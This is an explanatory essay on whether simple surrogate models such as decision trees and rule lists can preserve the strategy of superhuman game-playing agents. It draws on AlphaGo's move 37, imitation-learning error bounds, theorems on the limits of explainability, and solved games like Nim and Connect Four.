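# Can simplified models of game-playing AI preserve superhuman strategy?

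## The question, the systems and the terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act and strengthening the actions that lead to reward. Programs trained this way now play Go and chess better than any human, and one has beaten champion players at the team video game Dota 2. They rely on neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out a network's strategy by reading its weights. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, often fit a much simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, to the network's behaviour. People then study the simple model in place of the network, assuming that it preserves the strategy.

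Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, doubted that assumption for the strongest players: "It seems unlikely that superhuman strategies would be meaningfully preserved in simplified explanation models." The claim is one sentence in a short position paper from the German company Aleph Alpha and the University of Duisburg-Essen, and the paper offers no experiment, proof or citation to support it. Just before the claim, the paper describes a general trade-off. Models simple enough to read from the start tend to predict badly, while models built after training to explain a network accurately can be hard to interpret. The paper adds that even human-readable rules become incomprehensible once there are many of them. It doesn't explain how this trade-off leads to the claim about superhuman play.

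Part of that step may lie in their list of seven features (C1 to C7) that make strategic problems hard to explain. The right action depends on past and future states as well as what is visible now (C1). The actions of competitors and collaborators depend on one another (C2), and information is incomplete (C3). Players have to use short-term resources towards a distant goal, so a decisive action can look bad for a long time (C4). Players learn from experience and adapt to their opponents (C5). Rewards are sparse, so players have to plan far ahead against an adversary in real time (C6). The possible states and actions can far outnumber those of classical strategy games (C7). They say that OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, copes with all seven.

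C4 comes closest to an argument for the claim, because a simple model that rates actions by their visible effects would miss moves whose benefit arrives a hundred turns later. The other features mostly describe how hard the game is, and a hard game can still have a short winning rule. Their best example, Go, also lacks several of these features. It has no hidden information and no teammates, and C7, as they word it, goes beyond classical games like Go. If simple models fail to capture superhuman Go, hidden information and teamwork cannot be the cause.

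### How the agents choose a move

An agent here is a trained system that chooses actions in a game. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a game state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates how well the game will end for the player from a given state. For example, a policy might give a chess move a 40% probability, and a value function might put White's chance of winning from the resulting position at 55%.

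Search means looking ahead through possible continuations during a game before choosing a move. Go has far too many continuations to examine them all. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes how its subsidiary DeepMind dealt with this in AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a top Go professional. The policy network narrows the search to the more likely moves. The value network shortens it by estimating the winner from a position partway through the game, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end.

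The program explores one line of play after another from the current position. At each position *s* along a line, it picks the action *a* with the highest sum of two numbers. One is Q(s, a), the average result of the lines tried so far through that action. The other is a bonus proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the action and N is the number of times the search has tried it. At the end of the line, the program estimates who will win and uses that estimate to update Q for every action along the line. After many thousands of lines, it plays the move it has tried most often. The search rarely tries an action with a tiny P at first, but it keeps returning to the action if its Q turns out high enough.

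The agent chooses each move using two networks and a new calculation, so a simple model fitted to those moves has to compress all of that into one rule.

AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human expert games to predict what a strong player would do. This kind of imitation offers no direct way to find out that the experts are wrong, but self-play does. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. The rules of Go decide who won, so the training signal does not depend on human judgement of good style, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. It trained its network to predict the move that search chose. This improved the network's first guess,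 which in turn improved the next round of search. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

### Fitting a simple model to a strong one

A surrogate is a simpler, human-readable model fitted to a trained agent to explain it. To make one, researchers let the agent play many games and record each state along with the action the agent chose. They describe the states by features a person can understand, such as the number of pieces on each side, and train a decision tree, a rule list or a linear formula to reproduce the recorded action from those features. Researchers call this distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The same procedure can produce a smaller neural network instead of a readable model, and that network is usually called a student.

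A simplified model can predict a system's evaluations rather than its actions. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) fitted linear models to evaluations of 200,000 positions by Stockfish 18, the highest-rated chess engine when they wrote. Each model has ten yes-or-no properties of a position, of the type "the player to move is ahead in material", and a weight for each. It predicts Stockfish's score by adding up the weights of the properties that hold. A club player could read a model in a minute or two, whereas Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second.

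Fidelity is how closely the simple model's outputs match the agent's on a stated set of states. The most common measure is action agreement, the share of those states in which both choose the same action. The choice of states matters because a simple model that matches the agent in quiet openings may do much worse in a fight, and an average over both will hide the difference. Retained strength is a separate measure of how well the simple model plays the game on its own.

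### Move 37

When Andrulis and colleagues wrote of superhuman strategy, their main example was move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, and most discussions since have used it too. The game was the second of five and was played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, had lost the first game the day before. AlphaGo had Black, and it played move 37 on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent's stone towards the edge. They normally play it closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent keep more territory along the side.

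One of the English-language commentators said he had thought the move was a mistake. Lee, who had left the room, took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised its developers. He too found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. Kierulf (2016), a Go programmer, wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* the same day that the shoulder hit made AlphaGo's unusually early probe at move 15 and its supporting stone at move 29 work together, so well that Black ended with ten points of territory there. Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

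After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This number measures the move's rarity, though people often repeat it as a measure of brilliance. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, so its probability for a move was an estimate of how often a strong human would choose it in that position. Fan Hui reads the number the same way in his recollection for Google Arts & Culture, as the chance "of a player selecting that move". The number doesn't measure how good the move was or how confident AlphaGo was in it. Humans can find moves this rare, since Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played to win that game.

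AlphaGo must have chosen the move because of the other term in the sum described above, the action value Q, which comes from search and evaluation. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Q must have been very high to outweigh the move's very low probability under the model of human play.

Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, calls the move decisive and says that a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human, was more reserved in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. He wrote that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes over the move, and that both players had other choices about equally good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the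 same move. Wu's account deserves more weight on how much the move gained, because it rests on stronger programs' analysis of the position, while Hassabis's rests on how the game went. The move was very good and very surprising, but it probably did not win the game on its own.

According to Wu, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo's network learned mainly from self-play, and a move that a model of human players gave almost no chance is an ordinary candidate for it. A network can therefore hold the knowledge behind the move without deep calculation, but Wu thinks that knowledge probably does not fit inside anything a person could read. The continuations are easy to see, he says, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which comes down to a general sense of which positions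 one prefers. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz much the same about Go programs in general in *Go Lives*. He said that top professionals calculate about as well as KataGo but cannot match its judgement of the positions they arrive at.

A surrogate could fail to reproduce such a move and still have very high action agreement. AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game, so a model that reproduced all of them except move 37 would have an action agreement of 99%.

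### What "preserve" can mean

"Preserved" in the 2020 claim can mean at least three things. A simple model may keep the agent's moves, its playing strength, or the reasons its play works. A toy game shows how a model can keep one of these without another. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of at most twenty, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can force a win, because whatever the opponent takes, the player can then bring the total for the round to four. Suppose an agent has found this out by search. It leaves a multiple of four whenever it can. When the pile is already a multiple of four, every move loses against good play, and the agent takes one stone.

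The first example is a table that copies the agent's move for nineteen of the twenty pile sizes. Its only error is at three stones, where it takes one instead of all three. Its action agreement is 95%, but an opponent who knows the flaw can win from any starting pile above two by waiting for the pile to reach four and then taking one.

Another table lists the winning move for each of the fifteen winnable piles but removes three stones from the other five, where the agent removes one. Its agreement with the agent falls to 75%, but it does exactly as well against a perfect opponent because the two differ only where the game is already lost. Neither table shows why multiples of four matter.

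Conversely, a beginner might know why the strategy works but always count one stone too many in piles above ten. She can explain the strategy correctly, but she makes a losing move from every winnable pile above ten.

A surrogate that agreed with the original agent in every state that can arise would be just as strong, but surrogates of complicated agents do not reach complete agreement. Even perfect copying can fail to capture the reasons for the moves. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. Morse explains part of the second game by saying that KataGo steered into a very complicated corner sequence, which Shin played without error because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. Memorising the moves was enough for this, regardless of how well he understood them.

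Andrulis and colleagues do not say which reading they intend, and their paper gives some support to each. The sentence follows a complaint about the poor performance of simple models, which suggests that "meaningfully" refers to playing strength. A little later they say that making move 37 predictable would be far harder than the cases other researchers had considered, which is about moves. But their main concern is with experts who want to understand a counter-intuitive strategy and learn from it, so "meaningfully" most likely refers to reasons. The claim could be true on one reading and false on another, and agreement rates alone will not settle it.

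Which reading of the question matters depends on what the simple model is for. An engineer who hopes to replace a network with a readable program needs the program to win as often, but can accept different moves. An inspector who wants to check the agent before anyone relies on it needs the agent's actual moves, including the rare ones, because a summary that leaves out its strangest behaviour will make it look safer than it is. A player or planner who wants to learn from the agent needs the reasons for its moves, in a form that applies to positions the agent never met.

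There is a further difficulty for learning. Andrulis and colleagues noticed that in earlier work on explaining reinforcement learning, an explanation counts as good if it lets people predict what the agent will do, and the expert is assumed to understand the problem already and recognise the right action. With a superhuman agent, the expert may be mistaken, as the commentators in Seoul were. Andrulis and colleagues therefore wanted explanations to show projected future states, what-if scenarios, risks and the system's uncertainty, so that an expert could examine a strange move by its consequences.

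## Mathematical arguments about agreement and playing strength

An engineer who wants a readable replacement for an agent may need a different surrogate from an inspector who wants to understand the agent. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gave a short proof of this for neural networks that classify examples. Researchers had been extracting if-then rules from such networks since the late 1980s, and they judged the rules on fidelity to the network, accuracy at the task, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou and his colleagues had built an extraction algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. He asked which configuration they should prefer.

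### Fidelity against accuracy

Let N(x) be the network's answer for an example x, R(x) the answer that the extracted rules give, and h(x) the right answer. Over a set of test examples,

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

When the network gets an example wrong, rules that repeat its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. If the network is right on 90 of 100 examples, a perfect copy has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while perfectly accurate rules have 90% fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that researchers should pursue accuracy alone if they want rules to replace the network, and fidelity alone if they want to understand it. In the second case, they should even be wary of rules that outperform the network, because those rules cannot show how it works.

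The dilemma depends on the network making mistakes. A superhuman agent makes few by human standards, so a surrogate has few to copy or correct. But each of Zhou's examples has one right answer, whereas a game position often has several equally good moves. A surrogate can therefore choose a different move from the agent's without losing strength, as in the pile game.

### Measures for agents

Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* extends the argument to agents. It replaces accuracy with the reward that the surrogate collects during play, because nobody has a list of correct actions for an agent to match. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous. A player's actions affect which states it faces, so the surrogate and the agent will meet different states, and their agreement rate depends on whose states the researcher uses.

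In the formulas below, A(s) and S(s) are the actions that the agent and the surrogate choose in state s. The distributions d(A) and d(S) describe how often each state arises when the agent and the surrogate play, respectively. V̄ is the reward a player can expect from a state onwards, averaged over the states it reaches. In a game where only the result counts, V̄ is roughly the win rate.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
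|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the agent's states | Pr[S(s) = A(s)], with s from d(A) | How well does the surrogate predict the agent's moves in the agent's own games? |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | Pr[S(s) = A(s)], with s from d(S) | When the surrogate plays, how often does it do what the agent would have done? |
| Agreement on selected states | Pr[S(s) = A(s)], with s from a chosen set | How well does the surrogate predict the agent in the situations that matter for a particular purpose? |
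| Expected value | V̄(S) | How well does the surrogate play? |
| Value difference | Absolute difference between V̄(S) and V̄(A) | Is the surrogate about as strong as the agent? |
| Difference in occupancy | Δ(ρ(S), ρ(A)) | Does the surrogate reach the same states as the agent, equally often, and act the same way in them? |

In the last row, ρ is a policy's occupancy, the distribution of state-action pairs that arise when it plays, and Δ measures the distance between two such distributions. Bewley points out that if the surrogate's occupancy matches the agent's perfectly, the two are identical, so the surrogate would also score perfectly on the other comparisons. This holds only for states the agent reaches, since the match does not constrain play elsewhere. When the match is imperfect, improving it does not necessarily improve agreement or strength.

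Two players can have the same win rate and play very differently, so a small difference in value is weak evidence that they choose similar moves. An inspector would normally measure agreement on the agent's states, perhaps adding a selected set, while an engineer could use expected value alone. Bewley compares a surrogate made for understanding to sports analytics software, which helps teams analyse the game but doesn't play it. He also criticises researchers for training a surrogate on one measure and judging it on another. In the driving and Mario experiments he cites, larger trees fitted to an agent's actions did not play better.

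### How one deviation leads to others

Suppose a surrogate trained on a Go agent's games copies the agent for 29 moves and then plays a different move. This leads to a position the agent would have avoided, perhaps one with a kind of weak group the agent never leaves. The training data contain few positions like it, so the surrogate is more likely to go wrong again, which takes it further from the positions it was trained on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this as a compounding of errors.

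They also state how bad it can get. Let T be the number of moves the player makes in a game, and let each move gain or lose at most one unit of reward. Let J be a player's expected total reward, and let ε be the surrogate's rate of disagreement on the agent's states. Then

J(A) − J(S) ≤ T²ε

One factor of T in the bound T²ε arises because the probability of leaving the agent's line of play at some point in T moves is at most Tε. The other arises because a surrogate that leaves and never returns can lose one unit on every remaining move. Ross and colleagues note that the loss does grow this fast in some problems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since a player who loses at most one unit per move cannot lose more than T in total.

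Only the final result counts in Go, which lowers the bound on the loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the loss by R × T × ε, up to a constant factor, where R is the largest total reward a game can bring. If every move can earn one unit, R equals T and the bound is T²ε. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, R is 1 and the bound falls to Tε. The same result follows from the fact that the surrogate plays as the agent would until its first deviation. Its win rate therefore cannot fall by more than the chance that it deviates at all during the game, which is at most Tε.

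For a surrogate with 99% agreement over 120 moves, the bound Tε is 1.2. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, or 100 percentage points, so this bound guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when disagreement is below one move in 120, or about 0.8%. At 99.9% agreement, the win rate can fall by at most 12 percentage points.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that reduces the problem. The surrogate first learns from the agent's games and then plays some of its own. For every state the surrogate reached, the agent supplies the action it would have chosen. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the surrogate and repeat. The surrogate therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. If ε is now the disagreement rate on the surrogate's states, the loss is at most uTε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the agent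 makes all the later moves.

When the agent can recover from any single mistake within a few moves, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But some games contain states where one wrong action forfeits everything that would have followed. In those games, u can be as large as T, so the loss can again grow in proportion to T².

### Weighting errors by their cost

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the term "critical state" for, roughly, a state in which a wrong action hurts performance far more than it does in most states. Action agreement counts an error there the same as an error anywhere else, so the paper replaces it with a measure of how much each error hurts performance.

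Let V(s) be the reward to expect from state s if the agent makes every remaining move. Let Q(s, a) be the reward to expect if the player takes action a first and the agent makes the moves after that. The cost of the surrogate's choice in s is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, S(s))

This is zero when the surrogate copies the agent or picks something equally good. It is negative when the surrogate finds a better move, which can happen because a superhuman agent is not perfect. Bastani and colleagues prove that these costs account for the whole difference in strength:

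J(A) − J(S) = T × (average of ℓ over the states the surrogate reaches)

To see why, suppose the agent could take over from the surrogate after any move. Before the game, the expected reward is J(A). Each move the surrogate makes lowers it by however much worse that move is than the agent's, and by the end it has fallen to J(S). The formula is an exact equality and does not include the agreement rate.

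"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" then combines DAgger with an error measure that weights each disagreement by how much the worst available action would lose in that state. The surrogate's loss in performance is now at most Tε, plus a term that hardly grows with T, where ε is the weighted error. The factor u no longer appears separately, but failures in critical states still weaken the guarantee because they make ε large. A surrogate that is accurate in those states gets a good guarantee even if it disagrees with the agent in many others. The proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees do not have, so VIPER, the paper's tree-extraction algorithm, uses the weighting without the guarantee.

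A small decision problem in the paper shows how far agreement and reward can diverge. The player walks along a row of squares numbered from −k to k, starting at 0, and has T = 3(k + 1) moves. With k = 9, the squares run from −9 to 9 and there are 30 moves. Stepping down from square −8 leads to a prize of 30. Square 9 has a slightly smaller prize, set here at 29.5. Either prize ends the game, and so does walking off the left end, which gives no reward.

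The best policy is to walk left for eight moves, step down at −8 and collect 30. Suppose an agent plays this way and a researcher has only two possible surrogates for it, "always go left" and "always go right".

"Always go left" makes the same first eight moves as the agent. At −8 it goes left instead of down, reaches −9, and then leaves the row with a reward of 0. It disagrees with the agent on one of its ten moves, so its agreement is 90%.

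Following the rule "always go right" leads from square 0 to square 9 and earns 29.5. The agent would go left from every earlier square, even square 8, one step from the smaller prize, because there is still time to walk back for the larger one. The rule and the agent agree only on the final move at square 9, where just one action is available. Agreement is therefore 10%, although the rule earns more than 98% of the maximum reward.

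The reversal occurs because some disagreements with the agent lose far more than others. The first eight steps to the right lose nothing, because the agent could take over and still reach the prize of 30. The ninth gives up that chance and loses 0.5. The policy that always goes left makes a single mistake, which loses 30. As the row gets longer, the worthless policy's agreement approaches 100% and the good policy's approaches zero. Measuring agreement only on the nine squares the agent visits does not help either, because the worthless policy matches the agent on eight of them and the good policy on none.

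This artificial example proves only that choosing a surrogate by agreement can yield the worse one. It does not show that simple rules play badly, since the best policy here is itself a simple rule: go left to square −8, then down. The researcher gets a bad result because neither of the two permitted surrogates is this rule.

### A game of 120 moves

Suppose a surrogate has a 99% chance of matching the agent on each move of a 120-move game, which is a realistic length, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it matches every move is 0.99^120, or about 30%, so it deviates at least once in about 70% of games. To match every move in half its games, it would need about 99.4% agreement per move.

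Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A simple model will probably make many errors in complicated games and very few in quiet ones. At 99% agreement it makes 1.2 errors per game on average, which could mean twelve errors in one game out of ten and none in the other nine. Only 10% of games would then contain an error, but the agent's skill might matter most in those games.

A simplified model's playing strength depends more on how much its errors reduce its chance of winning than on how many it makes. Suppose an agent makes 120 moves per game and wins 90% of its games against some opponent. One simplified model agrees with the agent on 118 of those moves, or 98.3%, but gets two critical moves wrong. If each error lowers its chance of winning by 40 percentage points, it wins 10% of its games. A second model differs from the agent on 20 moves, but only where the alternatives are equally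 good, so it agrees 83.3% of the time and still wins 90% of its games.

A researcher could detect the first surrogate's fault by measuring agreement on critical states alone, but would first have to identify those states. Researchers usually do this by comparing the agent's estimates of V and Q, so the selection is only as accurate as those estimates.

Weighting a surrogate's errors by the value each move gives up is reasonable for an engineer who wants a strong replacement for the agent, but much less helpful to a Go player who wants to learn from the agent. If David Wu is right that move 37 gained little over the alternatives, this method would treat missing it as a minor error, even though the player would want the surrogate to reproduce the most surprising move in the match.

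### When the simple model cannot copy the agent

Foster and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about imitation than these bounds. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which rewards the surrogate for giving high probability to the actions the agent took. When the total reward has a fixed range, the surrogate can reach a given level of performance without needing more example games as the games get longer. However, their main analysis assumes that the surrogate's model family contains the agent's exact policy. That may be realistic for a student network of the same design, but it is disputed whether any readable model can match a superhuman agent.

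*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the family of policies available to the learner does not contain the expert's. Some error then remains regardless of data and computing power, and the learner must try things out in the environment to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes hurt performance most. The expert's states may also be the wrong ones to practise on. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. The paper's experiments on simulated movement tasks favour practising on states that good policies within the learner's reach would visit.

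This suggests that, in a game, the strongest simple surrogate may not resemble the agent very much. An agent with deep search can safely enter a complicated fight that a short rule list would lose. The rule list might win more often by steering towards quiet positions it can handle, which would lower its agreement with the agent.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the usual training method can miss a good approximation of the expert even when the model family contains one. They compare policies by the whole sequences of actions those policies produce. In their examples, the best model in the family stays close to the expert, but the trained model's error grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Any method that sums a separate loss for each step can have this problem. Another method avoids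 it in principle but is impractical to run. For one family of linear models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely.

When a decision tree fitted to a strong agent plays badly, the tree may be too simple for the task, or the training method may have missed a good tree of the same size. A poor result from one fitting method is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

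### Whether a perfect explanation must equal the original

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) made a broader argument against surrogates that doesn't depend on sequences of moves. She wrote that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell which cases are wrong have little reason to trust it.

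The argument conflates two meanings of "equal". Two models can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in size and form. For example, the agent in the pile game found its moves by search, but a one-sentence rule reproduces all of them.

Trained networks can have this property too. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for extracting a compact decision tree from a network that implicitly computes one.

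Rudin partly anticipates this objection, adding in brackets that if a perfectly faithful explanation existed, the original model would count as interpretable. Her argument then holds by definition, but it leaves open whether an unreadable network computes something that people could read in another form. She is still right in practice that anyone who has an exact, readable version should use it instead of the network.

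She also rejects the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Andrulis and colleagues start from. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about as well. This shows that a complicated model is sometimes unnecessary, but the evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something to people, unlike the points of a Go board.

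Rudin's stronger objection to using surrogates as a source of reasons is that a surrogate may match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could fit well even if COMPAS never used race directly. Similarly, a chess surrogate could predict an engine's moves from a feature that is correlated with what the engine uses, and high agreement would not reveal the difference.

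Two more recent papers formalize the intuition behind Rudin's argument as theorems about length. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. He proves that any explanation with lower complexity than the original must differ from it on some inputs. But this measure depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how many weights the network uses to compute it, so a network with millions of weights can have a short exact description. The theorem also does not rule out a shorter explanation that is wrong only on a few unimportant inputs.

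An agent trained by self-play must have a fairly short exact description. A program containing the rules of Go, the training method and fixed random seeds could retrain the network from scratch and then play its moves. This program would be far shorter than a list of the network's weights and would reproduce its play exactly, but a Go player would learn nothing from reading it about why a move works. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time or whether a person could follow the steps, so it is a poor proxy for readability in this case.

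Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Like Rao, they treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, though they acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

(prediction error) + (length of a completely faithful explanation) ≥ (complexity of the correct output, given the input)

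The prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts. The complexity is the average length, across cases, of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output.

The result limits explanations of long, unpredictable outputs, such as text or images, much more than explanations of a single move in a board game. Go has 361 points and the option to pass, so nine bits are enough to name any move. Even a sequence of 120 moves needs only about 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a sentence. The inequality therefore permits a very short faithful explanation of a very strong Go player, but it doesn't show whether a readable one exists. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, which is what a good surrogate would do.

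None of these theorems proves the claim by Andrulis and colleagues. A proof would have to show that, in a particular game, every rule short and clear enough for a person to use leads to much weaker play than the agent's. Whether this is true depends on the structure of the game, and nobody knows how to play Go or chess perfectly.

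## Games whose best play is known

A researcher who simplifies a Go or chess agent has to compare it with a player that also makes mistakes. Smaller games allow a stricter test, because a computer can work out the true value of every position. The method, called retrograde analysis, starts from finished games and works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is a loss for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Positions left unlabelled at the end are draws. Researchers can use these values to measure exactly how much value a simplified strategy loses.

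Let v(s) be the value of position s to the player about to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Let T(s, a) be the position after action a. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, uses this test for a correct move:

−v(T(s, a)) = v(s)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Every move that keeps the result the player could already force passes the test. Unlike action agreement, the test therefore does not penalise a surrogate for choosing a different but equally good move.

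Game theorists call a game weakly solved if they know a strategy that secures the best possible result from the starting position. They call it strongly solved if they know a best move in every legal position. A weak solution can be much shorter, because good play from the start never reaches most positions.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. The player to move writes each heap size in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every total is even, that player loses against good play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every total even on each turn. Mathematicians call this calculation a nim-sum, or exclusive-or.

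Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three column totals are odd, including the eights. Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the eights column, so the winning move must reduce that heap. The player should take seven counters, leaving 2 (0010 in binary), which makes every total even.

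The strategy works because each move changes exactly one heap. If all the totals are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. If any total is odd, the player can always find a move that makes them all even. The totals are all even on the empty board, so the player who keeps making them even takes the last counter.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim. In one position, its policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Search did not correct the error. The network had given the winning move so little probability that the agent had hardly tried it after more than four million simulated lines.

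The agents got worse as the board grew. With five heaps, the value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy. With six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, no better than chance. Yet the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, and a person who knows Bouton's rule could play any of them perfectly with pencil and paper.

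Zhou and Riis blame parity, or whether a total is odd or even. Seeing most of a Go board is usually enough for a fair guess about who is ahead, but hiding a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about the winner, so a network cannot approach the answer by combining partial clues. Two control experiments support this explanation. Replacing the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board roughly doubled the policy's accuracy. When Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, the original design learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. However, they tested only one type of network and do not rule out an AlphaZero-style agent that could master Nim.

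*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that networks with a fixed number of layers, and with weights and thresholds within fixed limits, cannot compute parity on boards of every size. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, but Riis's experiments suggest that they have a similar difficulty. On a board of 20 heaps, a network that received only the current position rarely found the move that made the totals even again. A network that also received the previous position, whose totals were all even, learned to find it, because comparing the two positions shows what the opponent changed.

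A small network can encode the rule even if it doesn't learn it from training. Garrido Merchán had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 write the weights of a network for three-heap Nim, without training the network on games. The network has 4,323 weights and plays correctly in all 512 positions.

In Nim, therefore, the short description contains the perfect strategy and the trained agent lacks it, which is the reverse of the situation that worried Andrulis and colleagues. A surrogate fitted faithfully to the seven-heap agent would be useless, but that would not be evidence for or against Nim having a simple strategy.

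### Connect Four

Connect Four has no known rule as short as Nim's, but a few readable rules are still very useful. Players drop pieces into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each piece falls to the lowest empty square in its column, and the first player to get four of their pieces in a row wins. In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) calculated that the game has at most about 71 trillion positions, far too many for him to store.

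On a board with only six columns, Black, who moves second, can avoid losing by following two rules:

- In the two columns at each edge, always reply in the column White has just used.
- In the two middle columns, answer White's first move by playing in the other middle column. After that, reply in the same column as White, or in the other one if that column is full.

The first rule gives Black every even-numbered square in the four outer columns, counting rows from the bottom. The second gives Black at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row. Every horizontal line of four crosses both middle columns and at least one outer column, so White cannot complete one in any row. Every diagonal line of four contains an even-numbered square in an outer column, which Black holds. White never gets more than two adjacent squares in the same column.

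A person could learn this strategy in a few minutes, and it secures at least a draw against any opponent. It does not always get Black the best possible result, because Black follows the same routine even when another move would win.

Allis gave his program, VICTOR, nine strategic rules and proved each correct. One rule, Claimeven, generalises Black's replies in the outer columns. VICTOR searches for a set of compatible rules that together block every line the opponent could still complete. If it finds such a set, the opponent cannot win, and the program doesn't need to examine the continuations.

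The nine rules were enough to find the result on every smaller board Allis considered, but he had to add search to prove that White can force a win on the standard board. VICTOR plays that win using a database of about half a million positions. This is a tiny fraction of the positions in the game, partly because the rules settle many of them and partly because White's good play avoids most of the rest, but it is still too large for anyone to learn. According to Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*, James Allen had announced an independent solution 15 days before Allis.

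Short lists of immediate tactics do much worse than Allis's rules. For several other games, Garrido Merchán's networks combine a list of priorities, such as "win if possible, otherwise block", with a table of exceptions for positions where the list gives a wrong move. On a Connect Four board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins, the list needed exceptions in only 0.72% of positions. The standard board has too many positions for such a table, so the network for that board used only a short list. It won more than 99% of its games against random play but lost all 800 games against a program that looked four moves ahead.

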